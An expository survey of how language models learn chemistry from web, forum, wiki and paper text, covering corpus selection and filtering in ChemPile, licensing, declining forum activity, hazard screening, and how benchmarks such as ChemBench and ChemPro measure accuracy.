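# Training language models on chemistry text from forums and wikis: effects on factual accuracy and the risk of learning hazardous procedures

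## How a language model learns chemistry from text

Large language models generate text piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous collection of existing text called a corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, and a small part of it covers chemistry: research papers, textbooks, encyclopedia articles, question-and-answer sites, patents, safety data sheets, and hobbyist message boards. A model's knowledge of chemistry depends largely on which of these pages its developer kept.

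The same page can improve a model's chemistry and teach it something dangerous. For example, a page might warn readers never to mix two common household cleaners because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. A model trained on that page may repeat the warning to users, but it has also learned which products make the gas. Deleting the page removes both the warning and the hazardous information. Developers face this choice across millions of documents, too many to read, so they rely on automatic filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing dangerous knowledge among the ordinary uses of data curation, alongside removing private and copyrighted material.

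### Learning by prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Vanillin melts at 81 °C". After "melts at", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Early in training, it might give "81" a probability of 2% and spread the rest over other numbers and unrelated tokens. The training algorithm then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. At 2% the loss is about 3.9, and at 10% it would be about 2.3. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next token. *From Generalist to Specialist*, a survey of chemistry models by Han, Wan and colleagues (2024), expresses the probability of a whole passage as the product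 of these token probabilities, so better predictions at each step make the whole passage more probable.

This procedure doesn't check whether a melting point is correct, so if a forum post gives 91 °C, the same arithmetic pushes the model towards 91. A fact that appears on ten thousand pages changes the parameters ten thousand times, while a fact about an obscure solvent may change them only once, and slightly, before later text undoes the change.

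### Where chemistry text enters

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model trains on text about every subject, which includes chemistry even if nobody planned for it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training recipe, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, compared with 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in all later training. Decisions about which chemistry pages to include are hard to revisit at this scale, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

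Mainly because of that cost, chemists who want a better model usually continue pretraining an existing general model on chemistry text, with the same next-token objective, instead of training one from scratch. Han and colleagues describe the amount of chemistry in ordinary web corpora as minimal, but they recommend this approach because general models already contain some basic chemistry.

In *MiST*, for example, Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with about three billion parameters, and trained it further on about 2.9 billion tokens, roughly one two-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B. About 1.4 billion of these tokens came from chemistry pages filtered from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and 1.2 billion came from research papers and preprints. Another 220 million were sentences that software generated from the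 records of 600,000 compounds. The remaining 80 million were ordinary web text, included to preserve the model's general language ability. *MiST* labels the FineWeb portion "general chemistry" and does not break it down by type of site, so any contribution from forums or wikis cannot be separated from the rest.

Model builders sometimes plan a specialised stage like this from the start and call it midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase that uses more specialised text than pretraining, still mixed with general text, and lasts longer than the fine-tuning that follows. Midtraining for *Olmo 3* (2025) took 100 billion tokens. For a chemistry page, midtraining differs little in practice from continued pretraining, because both expose a model already trained on general text to a high concentration of one kind of text.

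After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, because a model that has only learned to continue documents may respond to a question with more questions. Bran and colleagues fine-tuned on about a billion tokens, many of them from exercises in translating between chemical names and structures. The chemistry datasets in Han and colleagues' survey range from about 1.5 to 3 million instruction-response pairs. Forum text is attractive at this stage because question-and-answer threads are already close to the right format, but a bad answer does more damage here than in a corpus of trillions of tokens because it makes up a larger share of the data.

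Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and an automatic check rewards the right ones. This is a poor substitute for training on text. Bran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked on chemistry tasks only when the model already assigned correct answers a non-negligible probability. Otherwise, the right answer never appeared among the model's attempts, so there was nothing to reward.

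### What each kind of page contains

Chemistry pages differ in the sort of knowledge they carry. The broad tendencies below have plenty of exceptions.

| Kind of text | Mostly contains | Often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Reasoning, new results, methods for trained readers | Routine steps that every specialist knows |
| Textbooks and lecture notes | Definitions, principles, worked problems | Facts about uncommon compounds |
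| Encyclopedia pages | Definitions, boxes of numbers, uses, history | Practical detail |
| Question-and-answer sites | Reasoning about one person's problem, with corrections from others | Systematic coverage |
| Hobbyist boards | Practical procedure, improvised equipment, accounts of failures | Review by anyone qualified |
| Patents | Reactions and procedures in large numbers, in legal wording | Explanation |
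| Safety data sheets | Hazard codes, storage, first aid | Reasons, and a sense of proportion |

An open corpus such as Mirza, Alampara and colleagues' *ChemPile* (2025) includes most of these, but chemistry training corpora contain far more of some kinds of text than others. Han and colleagues report that the corpus for ChemDFM, a chemistry model, has 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million papers and 49 million tokens from 1,400 books. Almost 700 times as many tokens come from papers as from books, though a beginner's question is much more likely to be answered in a book.

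Vanillin, a food flavouring, is an example of the last row of the table. Its hazard codes stand for "harmful if swallowed", "may cause an allergic skin reaction" and "causes serious eye irritation". These warnings apply to the pure powder in a warehouse or laboratory. A model that learned the codes without that context could wrongly warn a cook against using vanillin in custard.

Practical procedures are the content that matters most for hazards, and the web holds a great many of them. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran 980,000 tutorial pages through an automatic pipeline and extracted 351,162 step-by-step procedures from 189,000 web domains. The pages covered fourteen topics, including food and law, so the count measures how-to text in general, not chemistry. They score a set of instructions as a failure if it contains even one omission, extra action or vague step serious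 enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. In one example, a model's otherwise sensible instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment failed because they left out the compulsory 30-day wait. A single error can spoil a chemical procedure at least as easily, and hobbyist boards, where people report which step went wrong, may hold details that a polished paper leaves out.

### Why chemistry is hard to learn from text

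One difficulty is that the same molecule has several names. Most people know the flavouring above as vanillin. Under the rules of IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical names, it is 4-hydroxy-3-methoxybenzaldehyde, which describes a benzaldehyde ring with a methoxy group at position 3 and a hydroxy group at position 4. Chemical software often uses SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. In SMILES, vanillin is `O=Cc1ccc(O)c(OC)c1`, where `O=C` is an oxygen joined by a double bond to a carbon, each lower-case `c` is a carbon in the aromatic ring, the two `1`s mark where the ring opens and closes, and the parentheses hold side branches. The same molecule can also be written as `COc1cc(C=O)ccc1O` by starting from a different atom.

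A chemist knows that a compound's common name, IUPAC name and SMILES string refer to the same substance, but a language model receives them as unrelated strings of tokens. General tokenizers also split SMILES as if it were ordinary prose, so the pieces need not match atoms or groups. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on simple one-step questions. The models correctly converted common names into IUPAC names 44.5% to 78.8% of the time, and into SMILES only 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Yet the reasoning models among them, which work through intermediate steps before answering, got about 90% of the questions on chemical properties right. Newer models have since overtaken all ten, so these scores will date quickly.

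A model that has learned both a drug's common name and its SMILES string can still fail to recall facts from the string that it recalls from the name. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven models the same questions about 896 approved drugs, changing only the notation. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, which has had extra chemistry training, could state what a drug treats 38.8% of the time from its common name and 2.1% of the time from its SMILES string. It did better from SMILES when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, with 94.6% against 76.7%. Even for 62 drugs whose common names it could write correctly from the string, it gave the right use only 3.2% of the time from the string, against 40.3% from the name, so failure to recognise the strings does not fully explain the gap. Adding the common name beside the string brought back most of the lost knowledge,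 which suggests that the model had learned the facts but linked them to the common name.

This suggests that the vocabulary of a training text matters as well as its facts. Forum posts and encyclopedia prose attach facts to common names, while databases and reaction records attach them to structures. Bran and colleagues tried to link names to structures by inserting a SMILES string wherever a molecule's name appeared in their corpus. The results from ChemDFM are a reason for caution about how well a model will learn that link from chemistry training alone.

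Reasoning helps models with some chemistry tasks. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested several models on 816 short-answer questions in organic chemistry. Reasoning models answered 50% to 57% correctly, and non-reasoning models 3% to 7%. Earlier models had scored close to zero at writing IUPAC names from SMILES, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 80% on one set of molecules, according to the study's preprint. A model can work out a systematic name from rules, but it must have seen a melting point in training or be able to look it up to give it to the degree.

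Many such numbers hardly appear in prose. *PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PubChem, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, held 119 million compounds, far more than any encyclopedia could cover. Other collections are largely closed. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* reports that the CAS registry of substances passed 250 million entries in April 2021, of which nearly 500,000 were openly released. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. The models did poorly on questions that depended on remembered facts, and a system that could search research papers did not solve the problem. Mirza and colleagues think the answers were probably in specialised databases such as PubChem and GESTIS, a German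 database of hazardous substances, where the study's human chemists had looked them up. More papers or forum threads would do little to help models answer such questions.

### Two different harms

One of two worries that Mirza and colleagues raise in the ChemBench study is that language models may give wrong chemistry advice to well-meaning people. Students use chatbots, perhaps to prepare experiments, and members of the public may ask whether a product is safe. Neither group is well placed to spot a mistake, and a mistake about safety can cause injury. The models scored low on topics including toxicity and safety, even though some could pass a German certification exam on handling dangerous chemicals. On the sample of exam questions, GPT-4 got 71% right and the human experts 3%. Models have been trained on a lot of textbook material, which exam questions resemble but questions from the public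 often don't.

The other worry is that a model will give correct advice to someone who wants to hurt people. Mirza and colleagues point out that a tool for designing harmless molecules can also help identify toxic ones, though making them would still take controlled materials and facilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model adds to what such a person could do with books and a search engine, which is a separate question from whether the model knows the chemistry.

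A corpus that makes a model more accurate about all of chemistry should reduce accidents, such as injuries caused by wrong first-aid advice. It could also make deliberate misuse easier, because errors in weapon instructions may prevent harm. Safety mechanisms in commercial models also affect accuracy tests. They sometimes blocked answers to ChemBench questions, so the scores on some topics slightly understate the models' knowledge.

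A hobbyist with no bad intent may get hurt following an accurate account of a dangerous procedure because its author took a precaution for granted and left it out. A check like the one in *How2Everything*, which tests whether the steps achieve their goal, could pass those instructions, and a filter for weapons content would probably pass them too.

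## Finding and selecting chemistry text on the web

Developers usually start from a crawl, a bulk copy of the web that a program makes by following links, rather than collecting chemistry pages site by site. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes the best-known crawl, which is also the source of the FineWeb dataset. Developers extract plain text from each file, pick out the pages about chemistry, and remove duplicates and poor-quality pages, discarding most of the crawl.

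ChemPile, the open chemistry corpus that Mirza and colleagues released in 2025, is a useful case because they published their keyword lists, sample records and classifier score. They gathered papers, textbooks, code and forum threads from chosen collections instead of a general crawl, but faced the same problems.

### Extracting the text

A file can lose text before anyone judges its topic. Common Crawl cut off PDFs at about 1 MB in the 2021 crawl that *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examines, so a long textbook or a thesis full of figures may survive only as a fragment. The study compares the fragments with the complete originals and defines the loss as E(1 − r), where E is the share of the corpus's tokens in truncated files and r is the fraction of those files' text that software can still recover. If truncated files hold 30% of all tokens and the software recovers a third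 of their text, 20% of the corpus is missing.

LibreTexts, a free textbook collection that grew out of a site called ChemWiki, is the closest thing to a wiki in ChemPile, which lists no encyclopedia among its sources. Mirza and colleagues wrote a program that strips menus, scripts, embedded media, acknowledgements and references from LibreTexts pages, leaving 114 million tokens. The program also discards chemical structures, because chemists draw them as pictures. A separate part of ChemPile recovers about 100,000 of the images with their captions, though one sample caption, from a chemistry textbook site, is about mild cognitive impairment rather than chemistry.

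Papers need more cleaning. To remove reference lists, the ChemPile software looks for clusters of publication years and cuts the text at the last complete sentence before them. It also deletes the captions of figures and reaction schemes. For preprints and safety data sheets, the team used software that reads text from page images. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, text from older papers may contain recognition errors. A misread digit can change a temperature or a hazard code while the sentence still reads normally.

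*SciLitLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to repair garbled text in 73,000 textbooks and 625,000 papers, which took more than 5,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A model can restore a garbled word from its context, but context doesn't help it restore a garbled melting point.

### Choosing the chemistry

Searching for keywords is the easiest way to select text on a subject. Mirza and colleagues collected the code in ChemPile by searching two large collections of public programs for the names of scientific software. Several of these names, such as Gaussian, Amber, Octopus and Jaguar, have other common meanings, and "Gaussian" appears in many programs that only do statistics. The sample record from the chemistry code simulates brain cells. It loads a neuroscience package called MOOSE, and was probably included because the keyword list contains an engineering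 simulator of the same name.

Keyword filters also misclassify prose. Words like "solution", "base" and "reaction" match pages on politics and cooking. A thread about why someone's homemade soap came out greasy is about chemistry, but it may contain none of the words a chemist would put on a keyword list.

Subject tags avoid some of these problems. Mirza and colleagues used the physics preprint server's categories to choose papers in materials science and chemical physics. *ChEmbed* (2025), a project on searching the chemical literature, selected the papers tagged as chemistry from 6.2 million openly licensed ones, which yielded about 118,000, or 2%. Tags miss relevant work filed under other fields, such as a toxicology study filed under medicine, and ordinary web pages don't have them. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) tries to supply the missing tags by labeling 24 trillion tokens of web text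 with codes compatible with the Dewey Decimal system, so a developer could select chemistry text by its number, 540.

Where there are no tags, developers can train a classifier, a small model that learns to recognize a subject from examples. ChemPile's classifier for papers was trained on 20,000 examples each of chemistry, biology, physics, mathematics and code. The team ran it on Europe PMC, a database of life-science literature with 27 million abstracts and 5 million full papers. It processed up to five chunks of 512 tokens from each document, with an overlap of 50 tokens between chunks, and combined the predictions into a weighted average. This covers at most 5 × 512 − 4 × 50 = 2,360 tokens. The full papers it selected average about 8,300 tokens, so its prediction for a paper of average length was based on little more than the first quarter. It could easily miss a biology paper with a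 long synthesis in its methods section.

Mirza and colleagues tested the classifier on about 150 web entries that they had labelled by hand, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.77 for chemistry. F1 combines precision (P), the share of selected pages that really are chemistry, with recall (R), the share of all chemistry pages that the classifier selects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 0.77, then 23 of every 100 selected pages would be off-topic and the classifier would miss 23 of every 100 chemistry pages. But a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.94 also give a score of 0.77, and so does the reverse. A developer who wants broad coverage would choose the high-recall version, and one who wants a clean corpus would choose the high-precision version, but both versions have the same score. The test also had only 150 entries. If 50 of them were chemistry, a measured recall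 of 77% would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. The entries came from a collection of mathematical web pages, which look little like biomedical papers.

In the published version of their paper, Mirza and colleagues print a sample document that the classifier labelled as chemistry with 99.85% confidence. The document discusses how American health insurers use treatment guidelines to decide which drugs to pay for. The record's five probabilities add up to 1, which suggests that the classifier had to assign every document, including medical ones, to one of its five subjects, with no option for "none of these". It accepted 10.4 million of the 27 million abstracts, or 39%, a high share for a life-science database. The dataset's documentation warns that some of the articles may only be related to chemistry.

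### Removing duplicates and scoring quality

Web pages are often copied, and each copy increases the page's influence on the model. To remove copies, software can compute a hash, a short code derived from a text, and delete any text whose hash matches that of an earlier one. ChemPile's code went through this check. The check takes little computation and deletes only exact copies, except in the very rare case that two different texts have the same hash. But it misses nearly every copy that matters on the web, because a mirror of an encyclopedia article with a different footer has a different hash.

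Looser methods compare the wording. Li and colleagues removed near-copies from their fine-tuning questions using Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This method works poorly on chemistry text. "Vanillin melts at 81 °C" and "Vanillin melts at 91 °C" are one character apart, so a program that merges near-copies could keep the wrong sentence and delete the right one. It could also treat the safety data sheets of two different compounds as duplicates, because their wording is mostly standard.

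To filter for quality, Li and colleagues had a large language model grade 50,000 texts from 0 to 5 on their educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, ran it over the whole corpus and dropped the lowest-scoring 25%. The method is practical because the large model reads only a small sample. It favours text that reads like a good textbook, so it probably gives low scores to a table of solubilities or a terse but correct forum reply. The method doesn't check facts, so a clear, well-organised page with a wrong boiling point may score highly.

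### What ChemPile contains

The first version of ChemPile, from May 2025, had seven parts.

| Part | Contents | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | Sentences generated from tables of chemical data | 29.4 billion | 38.3% |
| Code | Programs that mention scientific software | 18.0 billion | 23.5% |
| mLIFT | The tabular data again, with images and more notations | 15.0 billion | 19.6% |
| Paper | Research papers, abstracts and preprints | 14.1 billion | 18.4% |
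| Education | Textbooks, lectures, olympiad problems | 130 million | 0.17% |
| Reasoning | Stack Exchange threads, worked problems on spectra | 20 million | 0.03% |
| Caption | Textbook images with captions | 10.3 million | 0.01% |

The corpus contains 76.7 billion tokens. More than half come from tables that software turned into sentences using 1,636 handwritten templates. A typical sentence gives the energy a methane molecule needs to reach its first excited state. These sentences supply data missing from prose, but training on millions of them mostly repeats the same wording with different values.

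Nearly all of the Paper part comes from Europe PMC. According to Hugging Face, medRxiv, a server for health-science preprints, supplies 451 million tokens, more than twice as many as ChemRxiv, the chemistry preprint server. Document counts would also be misleading, because abstracts make up 89% of the documents in this part but only 23% of the tokens.

The forum text comes from three Stack Exchange sites, with 12 million tokens from Physics, 7 million from Chemistry and 1.7 million from Matter Modeling. These add up to slightly more than the table's total for the Reasoning part, so the figures are approximate. The software puts each question and answer into templates with varied wording, some phrased as instructions. The raw records have fields for the title, the question and one answer, but not for votes, dates or comments. A model trained on these records therefore lacks the votes and comments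 that readers of the sites rely on to spot bad answers.

Seven million tokens out of 76.7 billion is 0.009%, or about one token in 11,000. A developer who thinks the threads deserve more attention can show them to the model several times. If a source has n tokens in a corpus of N, and the developer includes it k times, its share becomes

kn / (N + (k − 1)n)

Chemistry Stack Exchange makes up 0.09% of ChemPile with ten copies, 0.9% with a hundred, and 1% with about 111. But a hundred copies of one thread push the model towards reciting that thread, including its mistakes, because the wording never varies as it would if many people had written down the same fact.

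A developer can also raise the share of chemistry text by using less of everything else. Mirza and colleagues describe an example training mix with all of the Education and Paper parts and a tenth of the Code. Adding the Chemistry threads to that mix, without repeating any, would bring them to about 0.04% of it, nearly five times their share of the full corpus.

The published version of ChemPile, from later in 2025, adds an eighth part, Instruction, which contains 396 million tokens of chemistry conversations and brings the total to 77.0 billion. A language model wrote these conversations by rephrasing the Reasoning part, the Education part and 100 million tokens of papers. Chemistry Stack Exchange made up roughly 3% of that source material, so forum answers make up a far larger share of the fine-tuning data than of the corpus as a whole.

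### What the model has already read

These shares describe only the text that a developer adds. A general model was probably pretrained on much of the same material. Dolma, an open general-purpose corpus, includes Wikipedia and Reddit posts, and the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text, includes Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. The FineWeb chemistry pages that Bran and colleagues used for *MiST* held 200 times as many tokens as ChemPile took from Chemistry Stack Exchange, and some of them may well be copies of the same threads.

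Overlap with general web corpora complicates any experiment on forum or wiki text. If training a finished model further on Chemistry Stack Exchange changes nothing, the threads may be useless, or the model may have already learned their content. Overlap also makes it hard for a developer to exclude a particular site, because leaving it out of a chemistry corpus does not remove the copy in the general corpus, or mirrors and quotations elsewhere.

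### Permission to use the text

Stack Exchange users license their posts under Creative Commons BY-SA, which allows reuse, even commercial, if the new work gives credit and carries the same licence. ChemPile's Reasoning part also has this licence. Five of the eight published parts forbid commercial use, and they hold about 76% of the tokens, so a company could not simply train a product on the whole collection. Licence terms can also change. ChemPile's code was under Apache 2.0 in May 2025 and under the stricter AGPL 3.0 in the published version.

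The Instruction part is licensed under CC BY 4.0, which is looser than the licences of the texts it rephrases. The Paper part's licence prohibits derivative works, and whether a machine's paraphrase of a paper legally counts as one is not clear from the licence table. *Lit2Vec* (2026), which builds a legally screened corpus of chemistry papers, lists restrictive and inconsistent licences and incomplete full texts among the main obstacles to reusing existing collections.

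Large companies can pay for access instead. Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, according to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*. Reddit raised the price of automated access in 2023, and many of its communities restricted posting in protest. It later made a licensing deal with Google. A university group building an open corpus probably could not afford such deals, and it would also need the right to redistribute the text.

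### Fewer new questions

The supply of new forum text is shrinking, at least on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly totals from the site's public database. Users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the peak, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The count fell to 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026.

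The database leaves out deleted questions, so the totals shrink with time. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) took its figure from the same database, and by late October the July count was down to 1,175. Deletions may also explain why *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives a higher figure, 25,566, for December 2024. Most deletions from older months have already happened, while recent months will lose more questions, so Cornelißen thinks the decline is steeper than the totals suggest.

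The number of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT existed, but ChatGPT sped up the decline. A study in *PNAS Nexus* found that activity on Stack Overflow dropped 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT (INET Oxford, *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*).

Trends on programming forums may not predict those on chemistry forums, though. Chemistry Stack Exchange was always small, and it too was declining before ChatGPT. Archived copies of the network's site list show about 23 new questions a day in 2019 and 11 in 2022, the latter a rate of about 4,000 a year. Reddit held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask factual questions with control communities, and ruled out a decline of more than 3.4% in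 the first months after the launch.

Newer posts may also be less independent of language models. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) finds that words these models overuse became more common in answers after ChatGPT's release, especially on sites with a lot of code. Some of the increase came from people who were already posting. Among 9,573 authors with at least three answers in the year before the release and three in the year after, use of these words rose about 60% as much as the site-wide estimates. Chemistry answers contain little code, so the effect there is probably weaker.

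The shortage of recent text matters less for most chemistry than for software, because facts such as the melting point of vanillin don't change, while a programming answer can go out of date with the next release. But old threads can be dangerously out of date on topics such as product recalls, new regulations and newly discovered risks.

### Screening for hazards

The May 2025 description of ChemPile mentions no screening for hazardous content. It describes selecting text about chemistry, removing clutter and deleting duplicates. It lists four limitations, which are leftover page decorations, names of authors and users, narrow coverage and off-topic material. It discusses safety only in relation to the data sheets, which Mirza and colleagues included to give the corpus good coverage of safety information.

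This is a little surprising, because several of the same researchers had pointed out the risk of misuse in the ChemBench study. They may have judged that openly published papers, textbooks and moderated forums added little risk, but the description doesn't include that argument. ChemPile takes nothing from hobbyist boards, where unreviewed practical procedures are more common.

If a corpus included such boards, the ordinary filters would not reliably catch dangerous pages. A chemistry classifier would select these pages because they are about chemistry, and a quality filter that favors clear explanation could rank a well-written dangerous procedure above a confusing harmless one.

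## Measuring whether chemistry answers are correct

Keyword searches, classifiers and quality scores depend on a page's subject and style, so they can't show whether training on it makes a model's answers more accurate. To find out, a developer has to train one model with the pages and another without them, then compare their accuracy on the same questions.

The questions must be absent from the training text, or the test measures whether the model remembers the answers. They should also come in several formats, because picking one of four options takes less knowledge than writing an answer. The developer needs to state the chance level (the score from guessing) and use enough questions that luck doesn't decide the result. Human chemists should take the test too, to provide a comparison for the model's score. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, one of ChemBench's creators recalls that the team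 had a growing collection of questions but didn't know whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be a good score.

### ChemBench, ChemPro and MMLU

Mirza and colleagues published ChemBench in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* breaks down a version with 2,634 questions by topic. Of these, 675 cover toxicity and safety, 429 organic chemistry, 165 physical chemistry and 149 general chemistry. The largest group, 1,000 questions, covers "medicinal chemistry preference". A sample question in Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* describes an early stage of drug discovery and asks which of two molecules the reader would rather develop.

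38% of the questions ask for a judgement rather than a fact, and training on correct melting points would hardly help with them. If they all offer two molecules, as the sample question does, random guessing would get 50% right, and the finished *MiST* model got 52%. A developer interested in factual accuracy should therefore use the scores for each topic and ignore the total.

The ChemBench team compared 31 models with 19 chemists. According to Chemistry World, OpenAI's o1 scored twice as high as the best chemist. Körner explains in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* that the chemists could use Google and chemical software for part of the test, while the models answered without these tools. The team also built a website that drew the molecules for the chemists, because most chemists don't read SMILES strings easily. But a specialist in polymers may know little about toxicology,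 so a test that spans all of chemistry probably favours a model trained on text from every field.

The chemists were better than the models at recognizing when they didn't know an answer. Some admitted that they couldn't answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, especially on questions about molecular structure. The team also asked the models to estimate their confidence. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates were reasonably reliable, but some other models' estimates looked random. Kevin Jablonka, who led the project, blames the later stages of training, in which people reward decisive answers.

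*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) follows a school curriculum instead. It describes 4,100 questions at four levels, although the counts for the levels add up to 4,110. The 795 easy questions come from web quizzes, the next 335 from Indian national textbooks for grades 9 and 10, and 665 more from the books for grades 11 and 12. The other 2,315 come from the 2020 to 2024 papers of JEE Mains, an Indian entrance exam. That exam has the same syllabus as the textbooks for grades 11 and 12, but the 45 models scored an average of 13 points lower on it than on the questions from those books. Baranwal and Vyas attribute the drop to questions that chain several steps or require unit conversions. More chemistry text might not help much with those, because the models already seem to know the topics.

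ChemPro has no direct human baseline. Baranwal and Vyas instead make what they call an indirect comparison with the exam's top 100 students, who typically score 97% to 100% on its chemistry sections. o1 got 76% on the multiple-choice questions from the exam. It looks superhuman on ChemBench and unimpressive on ChemPro, partly because the two tests compare it with different groups of people.

MMLU, a general knowledge test, is older and broader than the other two. Of its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, only 203 cover high-school chemistry and 100 college chemistry. ChemBench is also the name of a separate test, introduced in *ChemLLM* (2024), with 4,100 multiple-choice questions about molecules and reactions.

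### Correcting for guessing

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. To correct for this, subtract the chance level from both the model's score and a baseline score, then divide:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (baseline − chance)

The baseline can be a human score or the score of an otherwise identical model. Suppose an ordinary model gets 65% on a four-option test, and a copy trained without chemistry pages gets 45%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the copy kept (45 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 50%, of the ordinary model's above-chance score. Dividing 45 by 65 without this correction would give 69%. The correction matters even more for tests that developers use to check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test related to weapons. Without it, a model that had forgotten everything and guessed every answer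 would appear to have kept 38% of its knowledge.

A model can also score below chance. Baranwal and Vyas report that Qwen3-8B, a general model, got 13.8% on the hardest multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would do better, so ignorance can't explain the score. The model probably reached its output limit before it answered, or the scoring software didn't recognise its answers. Formatting also affected scores on ChemIQ, the 816-question test in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50% once the software could find answers in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer threads could likewise raise a model's score by teaching it to format its answers properly without teaching it any chemistry.

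### How many questions are enough

A test is a sample of all the questions one could ask, so its result has a margin of error. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 45% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 0.0157 and the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 42% and 48%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The table shows the margins for a score of 50%, including those for the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

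| Test | Chemistry questions | Form | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemPro | 4,110 | Multiple choice and numerical | ±1.5 points |
| ChemBench | 2,634 | 93% multiple choice | ±1.9 points |
| ChemIQ | 816 | Short answer | ±3.4 points |
| MMLU, chemistry only | 303 | Multiple choice | ±5.6 points |
| GPQA, chemistry only | 214 | Multiple choice | ±6.7 points |

Correcting for guessing widens the margin. In the example above, dividing by 40 points turns the 3-point margin on the copy's score into almost 8 points, even if the baseline is exact. So the copy could have kept anywhere from 42% to 58% of the ordinary model's knowledge.

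Developers can detect smaller differences if both models answer the same questions. The ChemIQ study used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one model got right. Suppose model A beats model B by 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions. If A alone was right on 60 questions and B alone on 30, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. If those counts were 230 and 200, the gap would still be 3 points, but luck could easily explain it.

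### Questions that leaked into the training text

Test questions often end up on the web. A student posts an exam question on a forum, someone replies with a worked solution, and a crawler copies the thread. If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share p of the others right, its score is

c + (1 − c)p

If a model would answer 45% of the questions correctly without having seen them, remembering the answers to 8% of them raises its score to 49.4%, a gain larger than the margin of error on 1,000 questions. The problem is worst when a developer wants to know whether forum text helps and takes the test questions from the same forums. The model trained on the threads would have seen the answers and the model trained without them wouldn't, so the comparison would show a gain even if the first model had learned nothing else from the threads.

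Baranwal and Vyas tested whether GPT-4o had seen ChemPro's questions in training. They gave it the start of a question to see if it could complete the rest, reworded questions, changed the numbers in them, and wrote new questions on the same ideas. A model that gives the old answer after the numbers change has probably memorised it. They found signs of possible exposure in about 8% of questions, but models trained on different text may have seen more. They also argue that the exam questions resist memorisation because they take several steps to solve. This is doubtful for multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by remembering one letter.

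The ChemBench team tried to choose questions that were hard to find online, but publicity makes them easier to find, and the Chemistry World article prints eight example questions. Some developers deliberately train on test material. Bran and colleagues' fine-tuning data for *MiST* includes about 650 samples from MMLU, so MMLU would be a questionable test for that model unless the samples came from outside MMLU's test set. Bran and colleagues tested the model's general chemistry knowledge with ChemBench.

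Software can search a corpus for long runs of words from each test question, but it will miss reworded questions. Writing the questions after collecting the corpus is safer. A program generates the ChemIQ questions and can produce new ones whenever the old ones leak or become too easy.

### Options that give the answer away

Multiple-choice questions can reward skill at eliminating options. One ChemPro question asks for the product of a reaction and lists 3,3-dimethyl-2-butene among its four options. That molecule can't exist as named, because one of its carbon atoms would need five bonds. A student could rule it out without knowing anything about the reaction, but the model in the example chose it.

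If a model can eliminate one absurd option from every question, it will score 33% by guessing instead of 25%. The corrected score in the earlier example then falls from 50% to 37%, even though neither model's answers have changed. The usual chance level doesn't account for how easy the options are to eliminate, which the developer would need to know.

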